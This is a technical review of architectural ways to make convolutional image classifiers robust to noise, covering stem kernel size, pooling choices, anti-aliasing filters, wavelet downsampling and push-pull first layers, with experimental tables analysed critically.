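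So most of the room for improvement is in getting the stem to smooth its input at all, whatever its size. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that networks trained on CIFAR-10 differ greatly in robustness depending on whether the first layer is forced toward low-, medium- or high-frequency filters during training.

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) come closest to testing kernel size directly in *First line of defense*. They replaced the usual 3×3 stem with a 15×15 one, raised the number of filters to 256, and added 5×5 max pooling. They trained without noise or adversarial images and tested with Gaussian noise of σ = 16/255 (0.063), which is close to severity 2 in CIFAR-10-C.

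| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, usual → new stem | Accuracy under noise, usual → new stem |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 → 83.1 | 73.3 → 78.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 → 80.4 | 75.1 → 67.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 → 87.1 | 44.1 → 80.2 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 65.3 → 54.9 | 34.9 → 48.1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.9 → 62.2 | 51.1 → 58.2 |

The new stem raised accuracy under noise in four of the five networks and lowered clean accuracy in all of them, by 5 to 16 points. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to noise shrank from 17.9 points to 4.7, but about 60% of that reduction came from the lower clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 gained 36 points, mostly because the standard version was exceptionally weak under noise. VGG16 did worse with the new stem, perhaps because Suresh and colleagues also removed its five pooling layers.

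Because three changes were made at once, these results don't isolate the effect of kernel size. Suresh and colleagues tested each change separately in ResNet20, but only on clean images and under attack. The 15×15 kernel alone cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 85.7% but raised accuracy from 27.2% to 45.5% under PGD attacks with changes of at most 1/255. Clean accuracy may have fallen because a 15×15 kernel covers more than a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image.

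Other evidence on adversarial robustness favours small kernels on small images. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested all 64 combinations of four kernel sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9, in the three stages of a residual network. Larger kernels did not reliably help on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and helped noticeably only once the images reached about 128×128 pixels. The study varied kernels in the body of the network and tested adversarial attacks, so its results apply only loosely to first-layer kernels and random noise.

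Nobody seems to have published a test that changes only the stem kernel of a clean-trained network and reports its accuracy on the noise files of CIFAR-10-C. Testing a ResNet-18 with stems of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9, with five seeds each, would take only 20 training runs. There also seems to be no published reply to Kim and colleagues, whose paper has since gone on to the 2026 ICML conference with the 506-place gain still in its abstract.

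## Average pooling, max pooling and wavelet filters in downsampling

A stem can average away some of the noise in the pixels, and so can each later downsampling step. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 ImageNet image to a 7×7 grid by halving its height and width five times, and each halving leaves one value for every four. Averaging the four values reduces the variance of independent noise to a quarter, while keeping one and dropping the other three leaves the variance unchanged.

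### Aliasing

Subsampling, which means keeping only every second value (or every third, and so on), can cause aliasing, where fine detail reappears as a false coarse pattern. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second pixel gives a row of 1s, or a row of 0s if the image shifts by one pixel, so the stripes become uniform brightness. A grid can represent a wave only if it has more than two samples per cycle. Halving the resolution therefore turns waves with a cycle shorter than four of the original pixels into waves with a longer cycle.

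Halving the resolution in each dimension leaves room for only a quarter of the frequencies. Subsampling moves the white noise from the other three quarters onto that quarter, so each remaining value still has variance σ². Filtering out those three quarters first would reduce the variance to σ²/4. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger that a classifier can mistake small, unrelated pixel errors for a change across the whole image.

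A 2×2 average also reduces the noise variance to σ²/4, but it is a cruder filter because it weakens some frequencies that the smaller grid can represent and lets through part of those it can't. Max pooling and strided convolutions suppress aliasing less well than average pooling, according to *Frequency Pooling* (2021).

A strided convolution could in principle learn to smooth its input before it skips positions. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) found that a trained classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it had the capacity to. According to *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020), learning such a filter requires a kernel that covers enough pixels and training that rewards smoothing. In many ResNets, the shortcut in the downsampling blocks cannot learn to smooth because it is a 1×1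 convolution with a stride of 2, which uses only one in four spatial positions.

### The noise error of average and max pooling

Theorem 3 of *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* compares how noise affects average pooling and max pooling. A pooling window holds k clean values S₁ to S_k (k = 4 for a 2×2 window), and independent Gaussian noise η_i of variance σ² is added to each. The error is the pooled value with noise minus the pooled value without it.

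For average pooling, the error is the mean of the k noise terms, so it has mean zero and variance σ²/k.

For max pooling, let S* be the largest clean value and η* its noise. The noisy maximum is at least S* + η*, since S* + η* is one of the values being compared. If the noise has zero mean, the noisy maximum is therefore at least S* on average, so the mean error is zero or positive.

The bias is easiest to calculate when all k clean values are equal. The error is then σ times the largest of k standard normal draws. For k = 4 that largest draw has a mean of 1.03 and a mean square of 1.55, so max pooling has a bias of 1.03σ and a mean squared error of 1.55σ², against 0.25σ² for average pooling. The gap widens with the window:

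| Window | Average pooling, mean squared error | Max pooling, bias | Max pooling, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.25σ² | 1.03σ | 1.55σ² |
| 3×3 | 0.11σ² | 1.49σ | 2.56σ² |
| 4×4 | 0.06σ² | 1.77σ | 3.41σ² |
| 6×6 | 0.03σ² | 2.12σ | 4.72σ² |

Kim and colleagues checked these figures with 200,000 simulated windows per size, and the results agreed to about two decimal places.

In flat areas, squared bias accounts for 1.06σ² of the mean squared error of 2×2 max pooling, about two thirds of the total. The remaining 0.49σ² is variance, about half that of a single noisy value. Max pooling therefore reduces random variation but adds a uniform upward shift that is absent from clean training.

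When one clean value is far larger than its neighbours, noise almost never changes which value is largest. Max pooling then has no bias and an error of σ², the same as reading a single value. Nearest-neighbour pooling, which always keeps the value at one fixed position in the window, has an error of σ² whatever the clean values are.

All these errors are relative to each method's own clean output, so they leave out the signal that pooling removes. If a feature raises all four values in a 2×2 window by 1, the average and the maximum both rise by 1. The noise is 0.5σ for the average and about 0.70σ for the maximum, so their signal-to-noise ratios are 2/σ and about 1.4/σ. If the feature raises only one of the four values, the average rises by just 0.25 and its ratio falls to 0.5/σ. For small σ, the maximum still rises by nearly 1 with noise of about σ, so its ratio is about 1/σ. Average pooling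 is therefore better for broad features and max pooling for isolated peaks, but the theorem alone doesn't establish which kind matters more in a trained network.

The calculation also assumes independent noise. Neighbouring values after a convolution share many of their inputs, so their noise is correlated, and averaging them reduces the noise less than σ²/k implies.

The methods differ more under impulse noise. At the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, it turns about 3.5% of the values white. If a network pooled the pixels directly, 13% of 2×2 windows would contain a white value, and max pooling would output white for each of them. Average pooling would reduce each error to a quarter of its size. Kim and colleagues note that a median would recover the clean value in a flat window if noise hits fewer than half of the values.

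### Changing the pooling layer in a ResNet stem

To test the theorem, Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch with three different pooling layers in the stem: the usual max pooling, nearest-neighbour pooling and average pooling. The rest of the set-up, including the five datasets and the test noise, was the same as in their stem kernel experiments. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-50-D and ResNet-101-D, variants that already use average pooling in the later downsampling steps. The table lists accuracy under noise on the test split, in percent, and the gain from average over max pooling, in percentage points.

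| Dataset | ResNet-50, max | ResNet-50, nearest | ResNet-50, average | Gain, ResNet-50 | Gain, ResNet-50-D | Gain, ResNet-101-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 | 15.8 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

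Average pooling gave higher accuracy under noise than max pooling in all 15 comparisons, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the size of the gain varied widely. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds, a gain smaller than the spread between seeds. The contrast between the large smooth surfaces of aircraft and the fine texture of plumage probably doesn't explain this variation alone, because the gains also depended on the network. In ResNet-50-D, the gain on birds was 5.1 points, while the gain on cars, which was 9.0 points in the plain ResNet-50, almost vanished. Only the large gain on aircraft and the moderate one on pets were consistent across all three networks.

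In the two D networks, clean accuracy with average pooling was within 1.6 points of that with max pooling on every dataset, so the gains do not come from better classification in general. On aircraft, noise lowered ResNet-50-D's accuracy by 37 points with max pooling and 25 points with average pooling.

The results for nearest-neighbour pooling fit the theorem less well. In a flat 3×3 window, the size a standard ResNet stem uses, max pooling has more than twice the squared error of nearest-neighbour pooling, yet nearest-neighbour pooling beat it in only 4 of 15 experimental comparisons. The upward bias of max pooling is therefore probably not the main problem for these networks. They gain from averaging, which neither max pooling nor nearest-neighbour pooling does.

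Kim and colleagues also tested ResNet-AA, which uses average pooling at every downsampling step. They describe it as marginally more robust than a network with average pooling in the stem alone. Averaged over the five datasets, pooling at every step was 1.4 points better than pooling in the stem alone for ResNet-50-D and 0.1 points better for ResNet-101-D, but 0.3 points worse for ResNet-50. So nearly all of the benefit came from the first pooling layer, which acts before most of the network's ReLUs can turn noise into a shift.

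### ResNet-C, D, T and S

Kim and colleagues turned to pooling after comparing four ResNet-50 variants. All four replace the 7×7 stem convolution with three 3×3 convolutions. They differ in the number of channels in those three layers and in how the later blocks downsample. The last five columns give accuracy under noise on the test split.

| Variant | Stem channels | Later downsampling | Pets | Caltech-101 | Aircraft | Birds | Cars |
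|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 24, 48, 64 | Average pooling | 38.1 | 59.7 | 29.9 | 26.3 | 55.0 |
| D | 32, 32, 64 | Average pooling | 36.1 | 59.1 | 30.4 | 27.7 | 53.2 |
| C | 32, 32, 64 | Strided convolution | 34.0 | 57.8 | 26.1 | 25.2 | 40.5 |
| S | 64, 64, 128 | Strided convolution | 22.9 | 49.5 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 28.5 |

The two variants with average pooling did best, but in the pairs that differ in only one respect, stem width made a larger difference on average than downsampling. These pairs don't support Kim and colleagues' view that pooling is the core difference among the four variants. C and D differ only in downsampling, and D was ahead by 1.3 to 4.3 points on four datasets and by 12.7 on cars. C and S differ only in stem width, and their scores differed by 8.3 to 20.6 points. The gap averaged 12.7 points for stem width and 4.6 for downsampling. The stem-width gap was larger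 on every dataset except cars, where the two were nearly equal.

Theorem 3 does not involve stem width, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. Part of S's deficit may be unrelated to noise. The comparison reports only accuracy under noise, and 5.5% on 102 kinds of aircraft is so low that the network may have trained badly under a recipe tuned for something else. Accuracy on clean images would have shown whether it did.

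The pet results are also shaky, because the accuracies of C, D and T have standard deviations of 10 to 11 points over the five seeds. ResNet-50-D with max pooling scored 36.1% in this comparison and 47.8% in the pooling experiment, although the network was apparently the same. A gap of two points between C and D on pets therefore means little. The pooling experiment is better evidence that average pooling helps, because its spreads are smaller and its clean accuracies are matched.

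### Filtering before subsampling

Average pooling filters before subsampling, but there are better filters. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) showed how to add one while keeping max pooling. Max pooling with a stride of 2 is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing, so Zhang placed a small blur between the two.

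In Zhang's example, max pooling over pairs turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one position, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur before subsampling, the outputs for the original and shifted signals are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. For a strided convolution, the fix is to run the convolution at every position, apply the ReLU, blur, and then subsample. For average pooling, a wider blur replaces the plain mean.

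The blur was meant to keep predictions stable when the image shifts, but it also has a noise gain. The table lists that gain for the filters Zhang used in ResNet-50, next to the ImageNet-C results. Each filter applies the listed weights along both axes. The mCE is AlexNet-normalized and covers all 15 corruptions.

| Weights along each axis | Noise gain | mCE | Mean raw error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 76.4 | 60.6% |
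| (1, 1) / 2 | 0.25 | 75.2 | 59.5% |
| (1, 2, 1) / 4 | 0.14 | 73.7 | 58.4% |
| (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) / 16 | 0.07 | 73.4 | 58.1% |

Clean accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because a blur discards information. This gain accounts for about a third of the fall in raw error. Zhang reports that performance improved most on high-frequency corruptions such as noise and pixelation. Rusak and colleagues also measured a gain on noise for a ResNet-50 with smoothing in its downsampling.

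The method takes the maximum before blurring, so in flat areas of a noisy image, the values that reach the blur already have the upward bias of max pooling. The blur can reduce the random part of the error but not this bias.

Non-linear layers can also cause aliasing, even in networks with blur filters. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a one-pixel shift still changed the predictions of ImageNet networks with blur filters up to 20% of the time on images unlike those in training, and suggests non-linear layers as the cause. A ReLU cuts off a smooth wave at zero, leaving a sharp corner that contains frequencies too high for the grid to represent. These immediately appear as lower frequencies, before a later blur can remove them.

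Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, studied where in a network to place low-pass filters. They put fixed filters at selected points in ResNet and EfficientNet, mainly where the existing layers could not have learned to filter, and reported substantial gains on ImageNet-C without extra weights. They also found that data augmentation alone does not prevent aliasing. Every filter removes some useful detail along with the aliasing.

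### WaveCNet

Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, took the idea further and dropped max pooling altogether. Their networks, called WaveCNets, downsample with a discrete wavelet transform, which splits a feature map into a coarse version and three maps of fine detail. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, uses the low-pass filter (1, 1)/√2 and the high-pass filter (1, −1)/√2. Applying one of the two along the rows and one along the columns gives four combinations. For a 2×2 block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the four outputs are:

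| Band | Value for the block | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Low-low | (a + b + c + d) / 2 | The coarse picture |
| High band 1 | (a + b − c − d) / 2 | Change from top to bottom |
| High band 2 | (a − b + c − d) / 2 | Change from left to right |
| High band 3 | (a − b − c + d) / 2 | Diagonal change |

Each band has half the height and width of the original, and the four together contain enough information to rebuild it exactly. A WaveCNet passes the low-low band to the next layer and discards the other three. Li and colleagues replace each type of downsampling layer by a fixed rule:

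- Max pooling with a stride of 2 becomes the low-low band of the transform.
- Average pooling with a stride of 2 also becomes the low-low band.
- A convolution with a stride of 2 becomes a convolution with a stride of 1, followed by the low-low band.

If the noise is independent, each band has noise of variance σ², because its four squared weights add up to 1. Discarding three bands therefore removes three quarters of the noise. The low-low band is twice the mean of the block, so it has the same signal-to-noise ratio as 2×2 average pooling. A WaveCNet with the Haar wavelet thus in effect uses average pooling for all its downsampling.

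Other wavelets overlap with Zhang's method just as closely. Li and colleagues criticize Zhang's filters as ad hoc because they come from Pascal's triangle. But the low-pass filter of their Cohen 2.2 wavelet is, up to a scale factor, Zhang's (1, 2, 1) filter, and that of the Cohen 3.3 wavelet is (1, 3, 3, 1), another row of the triangle. With these wavelets, the main difference between the two designs in a max pooling layer is that WaveCNet leaves out the maximum.

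Li and colleagues trained WaveCNets on clean ImageNet images with the standard recipe and tested them on the three noise types of ImageNet-C. Their score is the noise mCE, the AlexNet-normalized corruption error averaged over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The journal version, *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021), contains the complete results for ten wavelets:

| Network | Clean accuracy, original → Haar | Noise mCE, original → Haar | Lowest noise mCE among ten wavelets |
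|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.4 → 74.1 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 85.6 (Cohen 4.4) |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 → 71.5 | 89.0 → 80.9 | 80.4 (Cohen 2.2) |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 → 74.4 | 83.1 → 76.6 | 72.7 (Daubechies 2) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 76.9 | 81.3 → 78.5 | 72.1 (Cohen 5.5) |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 → 78.2 | 75.3 → 70.5 | 65.1 (Cohen 2.2) |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.7 → 75.3 | 82.3 → 78.3 | 76.0 (Cohen 4.4) |

The best-known result is for ResNet-18, where the Cohen 2.2 wavelet lowered noise mCE from 88.97 to 80.38 and raised clean accuracy from 69.76% to 71.62%. Noise mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's error. If AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, as Rusak and colleagues report, the wavelet raised accuracy on that noise only from about 23% to about 29%. Noise augmentation gave a ResNet-50 a gain about six times as large on the same corruption.

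The last column overstates the gains because it reports the best of ten results, chosen on the test images. The ranking of the wavelets also looks partly random. For ResNet-34, the noise mCE was 79.0, 73.2 and 82.0 with the Daubechies filters of order 4, 5 and 6, each slightly longer than the last. Such a smooth change in the filter should not produce these jumps, so results probably vary by several points between training runs. The Haar column is a fairer summary because it uses the same wavelet for all networks. Its average gain is 5.2 points across the five networks other than VGG16.

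### Why VGG16 did not improve

On VGG16, the Haar wavelet changed the noise mCE by 0.2 points, and several wavelets made it worse. Clean accuracy still went up by 0.3 to 1.0 points with the symmetric wavelets. Li and colleagues conclude that VGG16 may be a poor architecture for noise robustness, but this mostly restates the result.

A possible reason is that the networks downsample differently. VGG16 downsamples only through its five max pooling layers, each of which follows several 3×3 convolutions. The ResNets have one max pooling layer and otherwise downsample with strided convolutions, including 1×1 shortcuts that skip three quarters of their input. WaveCNets may therefore help where the original network discarded values without using them. This explanation conflicts with the ResNet-AA results, in which repairing the later downsampling steps added almost nothing beyond average pooling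 in the stem. However, the two experiments used different datasets and noise strengths, and neither isolated the shortcut.

### Variants that keep the high bands

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 in two versions that keep the high bands. One averages the four bands into a single map, and the other stacks them as separate channels, which raises the number of weights from 11.7 million to 21.6 million. They tested both with six wavelets.

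| ResNet-18 version | Clean accuracy, Haar | Noise mCE, Haar | Noise mCE, mean of six wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 89.0 | |
| Low-low band only | 71.5 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Average of the four bands | 70.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| All four bands stacked | 71.9 | 81.8 | 82.3 |

Li and colleagues think these results suggest that the high-frequency bands reintroduce noise. The version that averages the bands did worst of the three, and the stacked version did not clearly beat the low-low band on noise despite its extra weights. A ResNet-34 with the low-low band has about as many weights as the stacked version and did much better.

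The stacked version discards nothing, yet its average noise mCE was only half a point worse than that of the version that discards three quarters of the noise, and it was slightly better with three of the six wavelets. Most of the improvement over the original network therefore did not depend on discarding the high bands.

The version that averages the bands is even more puzzling, because it does no filtering. The four Haar outputs for a block sum to 2a, since b, c and d cancel, so their average is a/2 and the layer keeps one value in four. A convolution with a stride of 1 followed by this layer is a strided convolution, up to a scale factor. The network is therefore almost the original ResNet-18, with nearest-neighbour pooling in place of max pooling. Yet its noise mCE was 5.8 points better than the original's, compared with an 8.1-point improvement for the Haar WaveCNet.

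Only about 2.3 of the 8.1 points can be attributed to the filter with any confidence. Most of the difference came either from removing max pooling or from something unrelated to downsampling that distinguishes the networks Li and colleagues trained from the published PyTorch model they used as a baseline. The pooling experiment of Kim and colleagues gives little support to the first explanation, since nearest-neighbour pooling usually did no better than max pooling there. Filter strength also hardly mattered. The Haar, Cohen 2.2 and Cohen 3.3 filters have noise gains of 0.25, 0.14 and 0.10 relative to the signal, and ResNet-18 scored 80.9, 80.4 and 81.0 with them.

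Denoising images before passing them to the network helped even less. In the 2021 version, Li and colleagues split each noisy image into the four bands, moved every value in the high-frequency bands 0.1 closer to zero (stopping at zero), and rebuilt the image. This lowered the noise mCE of the original networks by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

### Where discarding detail does harm

Longer wavelet filters reduced clean accuracy. With the Daubechies filter of order 6, which has 12 weights, it fell from 73.4% to 69.1% for VGG16 and from 69.8% to 68.7% for ResNet-18. The longer filter did not remove more noise, because all Daubechies filters have the same noise gain relative to the signal. VGG16 also did worse on noise, with an mCE of 93.7 instead of 87.6.

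The wavelet layers also made some networks less robust to JPEG compression. With the Haar wavelet, the normalized error on JPEG images rose from 85.5 to 87.8 for ResNet-18, from 74.6 to 80.2 for ResNet-34 and from 74.6 to 77.1 for DenseNet-121, while ResNet-50's stayed about the same. The mean over all 15 corruptions would not show this, because error fell on most of the others.

The Haar wavelet also improved ResNet-18 on fog, where normalized error fell from 78.5 to 73.3, and on changed contrast, where it fell from 78.3 to 75.7. The low-pass filter that Yin and colleagues put in front of a Wide ResNet had increased the error on both. The difference is probably due to the filter's position. Yin and colleagues removed most of the frequencies from the image before the first layer, whereas a WaveCNet filters feature maps after convolutions have already used the fine detail, and it mainly removes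 information that the smaller grid could not represent anyway.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The evidence on CIFAR-10-C is much thinner and less encouraging. Grabinski and colleagues designed a downsampling layer that removes aliasing completely. FrequencyLowCut pooling works in three steps:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the feature map, which expresses it as a sum of waves.
2. Keep only the central quarter of the frequency grid, the waves that the smaller map can represent.
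3. Transform the result back into a map of half the height and width.

They tested it in a Preact-ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 that normalizes before each convolution instead of after it. Under clean training, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.38% to 74.70%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. The mean covers 15 corruption types, three of them noise, so if the whole 0.32-point gain had come from noise, noise accuracy would have risen by 1.6 points. It could have risen more only if accuracy on other corruptions fell. Changing the random seed can also produce a 0.32-point difference.

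Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust. Their FrequencyLowCut pooling layer made a large difference only when combined with adversarial training by a fast one-step method. With that training, accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 36.7%, compared with zero for the same network with ordinary downsampling. Zhang's blur and a wavelet layer, trained the same way, reached 0.1% and 5.9%. These results concern the layer's interaction with adversarial training and have little bearing on random noise.

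The ImageNet-style experiments help explain the small gain under clean training. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the pooling layer in the stem. ResNets for CIFAR-10 usually have no pooling there, because a 32×32 image is too small to downsample that early. They first downsample after several convolutions and ReLUs at full resolution, and by then part of the noise has become a shift that no linear filter can remove.

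Zhang also trained networks on CIFAR-10, but tested them on clean and shifted images, not noisy ones. VGG13 gave the same label to two shifted copies of an image 96.6% of the time with ordinary max pooling and 98.8% with the strongest blur, but its accuracy on randomly shifted images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%. In a DenseNet, whose only two downsampling layers already use average pooling, a stronger blur raised this consistency from 97.7% to 98.9% and accuracy from 94.4% to 94.6%.

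## First layers modelled on the visual cortex

In a CIFAR-10 network, a smoothing filter at the first downsampling step comes too late to remove much of the noise. A change to the first layer acts sooner, and several groups have modelled that layer on the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 neurons respond to edges or stripes of one orientation in one small part of the visual field, and the first-layer filters of networks trained on photographs look similar. Unlike ordinary convolutions, however, some V1 neurons also suppress their response when a pattern appears with light and dark swapped, and all V1 neurons fire with some randomness.

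### The push-pull layer

Neuroscientists call this kind of suppression push-pull inhibition. The region of the image that suppresses a neuron is usually larger than the region that excites it. Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2020), in *Enhanced robustness of convolutional networks with a push–pull inhibition layer*, turned the idea into a replacement for the first convolution:

P(I) = Θ(k ∗ I) − α · Θ(−k↑h ∗ I)

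Here I is the image, k a learned filter, ∗ the convolution and Θ the ReLU. The filter −k↑h is a copy of k, enlarged by a factor h, with its signs flipped. The layer subtracts the response of this "pull" filter, multiplied by an inhibition strength α, from the response of the "push" filter k. Training adjusts only k, and the layer derives the pull filter from it at every step, so the network gains no weights. The main experiments used α = 1 and h = 2, which gives a 3×3 push filter a 7×7 pull filter.

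A row of seven pixels is enough to show the effect. The push filter in this example is (−1, 0, 1), which detects a step from dark to light across the middle three pixels. Stretching it to seven values by linear interpolation gives (−1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The pull response is this enlarged filter's response with its sign flipped, and any result below zero is set to zero.

| Row of pixels | Push response | Enlarged filter's response | Pull response | Output (α = 1) |
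|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real edge: 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Noise on flat grey: 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Other noise on flat grey: 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.2 |

A real edge looks like an edge at both sizes, so the pull response is zero and the output is unchanged. Noise often looks like an edge only in the middle three pixels. In the second row, the wider neighbourhood points the other way, and the pull response cancels the false response. In the third row, the wider neighbourhood happens to point the same way, so the false response remains.

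With independent Gaussian noise on a flat patch, the push response is positive half the time. In this example, the pull weakens about 41% of those false responses and eliminates about 23%. This helps because fewer false responses are positive, and only positive values pass the ReLU that usually follows the first layer. The pull doesn't lower the noise gain, which is about 2.05 for the push-pull output and 2 for the plain filter.

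### Push-pull results on CIFAR-10-C

Strisciuglio and colleagues trained each of seven networks twice on clean CIFAR-10 images with flips and crops, once with an ordinary first layer and once with a push-pull layer. The numbers in a DenseNet's name are its depth and the number of channels each layer adds. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent without and with the push-pull layer, averaged over the five severities. Noise accuracy is the mean over the four noise types.

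| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Speckle | Noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.4 → 91.7 | 42.6 → 50.1 | 54.3 → 60.0 | 58.1 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 58.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 92.7 → 92.9 | 41.6 → 52.2 | 52.7 → 62.9 | 54.3 → 64.5 | 56.5 → 66.0 | 51.3 → 61.4 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.2 → 93.1 | 45.5 → 51.6 | 57.1 → 61.9 | 61.2 → 64.5 | 60.8 → 64.6 | 56.1 → 60.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.4 → 93.0 | 43.3 → 55.1 | 56.0 → 64.3 | 55.3 → 66.9 | 60.3 → 66.4 | 53.7 → 63.2 |
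| DenseNet-40-12 | 93.6 → 92.9 | 31.3 → 47.7 | 43.8 → 57.6 | 49.8 → 60.9 | 48.9 → 60.3 | 43.4 → 56.6 |
| DenseNet-100-12 | 95.3 → 95.0 | 43.8 → 54.8 | 56.0 → 65.6 | 59.3 → 62.0 | 60.9 → 68.2 | 55.0 → 62.7 |
| DenseNet-100-24 | 96.1 → 95.5 | 42.2 → 57.2 | 55.9 → 67.7 | 53.6 → 65.8 | 61.3 → 70.7 | 53.2 → 65.3 |

The push-pull layer raised accuracy in all 28 comparisons. On average, accuracy rose by 11.2 points for Gaussian noise, 9.2 for shot noise, 8.0 for impulse noise and 7.3 for speckle noise, while clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. This is the strongest evidence so far that changing one layer can improve noise accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in networks trained without noise. The size of the gain is less certain, because Strisciuglio and colleagues seem to have trained each network once. Noise accuracy rose by 10.1 points in ResNet-32 but only 4.5 in ResNet-44, which the difference in depth hardly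 explains.

Accuracy under some other corruptions fell slightly in most networks. It fell in six of the seven on images with changed contrast, by 0.9 to 3.2 points, and in six on images with snow. Accuracy on JPEG-compressed images rose in all seven, by 1.7 to 3.7 points.

To normalize the errors, Strisciuglio and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet adapted to CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was only 86.1%, but it scored 61.6% under Gaussian noise and 68.2% under shot noise, better than every push-pull network. Its accuracy over the four noise types was 63.1%, which only two of the seven push-pull networks beat. The push-pull layer therefore recovered part of the noise robustness that the deeper, more accurate networks lacked.

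### Does the subtraction help, or the larger filter?

A push-pull layer with h = 2 covers a 7×7 neighbourhood, while the ordinary stem it replaced covers 3×3. Some of the gain could therefore come from the larger area alone, as in the experiments on stem kernel size. A fair control would be an ordinary 7×7 convolution, which Strisciuglio and colleagues did not test.

The 2019 preprint *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* varies h and α in a Wide ResNet-16-10 and tests it on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The setting h = 1, α = 1 is a useful accidental control. The pull filter is then −k, and because Θ(r) − Θ(−r) = r for any response r, the layer is an ordinary convolution. Any difference between this network and the baseline should come from chance in training, unless the code departs from the formula.

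| First layer | Pull filter | Clean accuracy | σ = 0.032 | σ = 0.071 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | None | 95.9 | 81.2 | 40.6 | 22.5 |
| h = 1, α = 1 | 3×3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| h = 1.5, α = 1 | 5×5 | 95.8 | 85.4 | 52.0 | 34.4 |
| h = 2, α = 0.5 | 7×7 | 95.6 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| h = 2, α = 1 | 7×7 | 95.5 | 85.1 | 55.4 | 36.1 |
| h = 2, α = 1.5 | 7×7 | 95.6 | 88.0 | 58.9 | 36.8 |

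The baseline did 6.3 points worse than its equivalent network at σ = 0.10, the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The standard push-pull setting (h = 2, α = 1) beat the baseline by 13.6 points there, but beat the equivalent network by only 7.3. The push-pull layer still helps, since every setting with an enlarged pull filter did better than both networks, but a gain of five or six points in a single pair of networks could be due to chance.

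Enlarging the pull filter mattered more than the strength of the inhibition. Averaged over three values of α, accuracy at σ = 0.10 was 26.3% with a 3×3 pull filter, 37.3% with a 5×5 one and 38.0% with a 7×7 one. This fits the worked example, in which the pull helps only because it covers pixels that the push filter doesn't. Filter size alone could also explain the result.

In the preprint, a very thin Wide ResNet-28-1 with a push-pull layer and 0.36 million weights scored 30.6% at σ = 0.10, compared with 29.7% for an ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10 with 36.4 million weights. The thin network's clean accuracy was 92.9%, about three points lower than the ordinary network's.

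### Later push-pull networks

Researchers have since extended the layer without settling why it works. In *PushPull-Net*, Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024) put a new version in the first layer of ResNets for ImageNet. They attribute its effect to push and pull responses of similar size, which cancel where the filter's preferred pattern is absent. Their ResNet-50 reached an AlexNet-normalized mCE of 49.95% on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7% for the standard ResNet-50. But they combined the layer with PRIME, a data augmentation method, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

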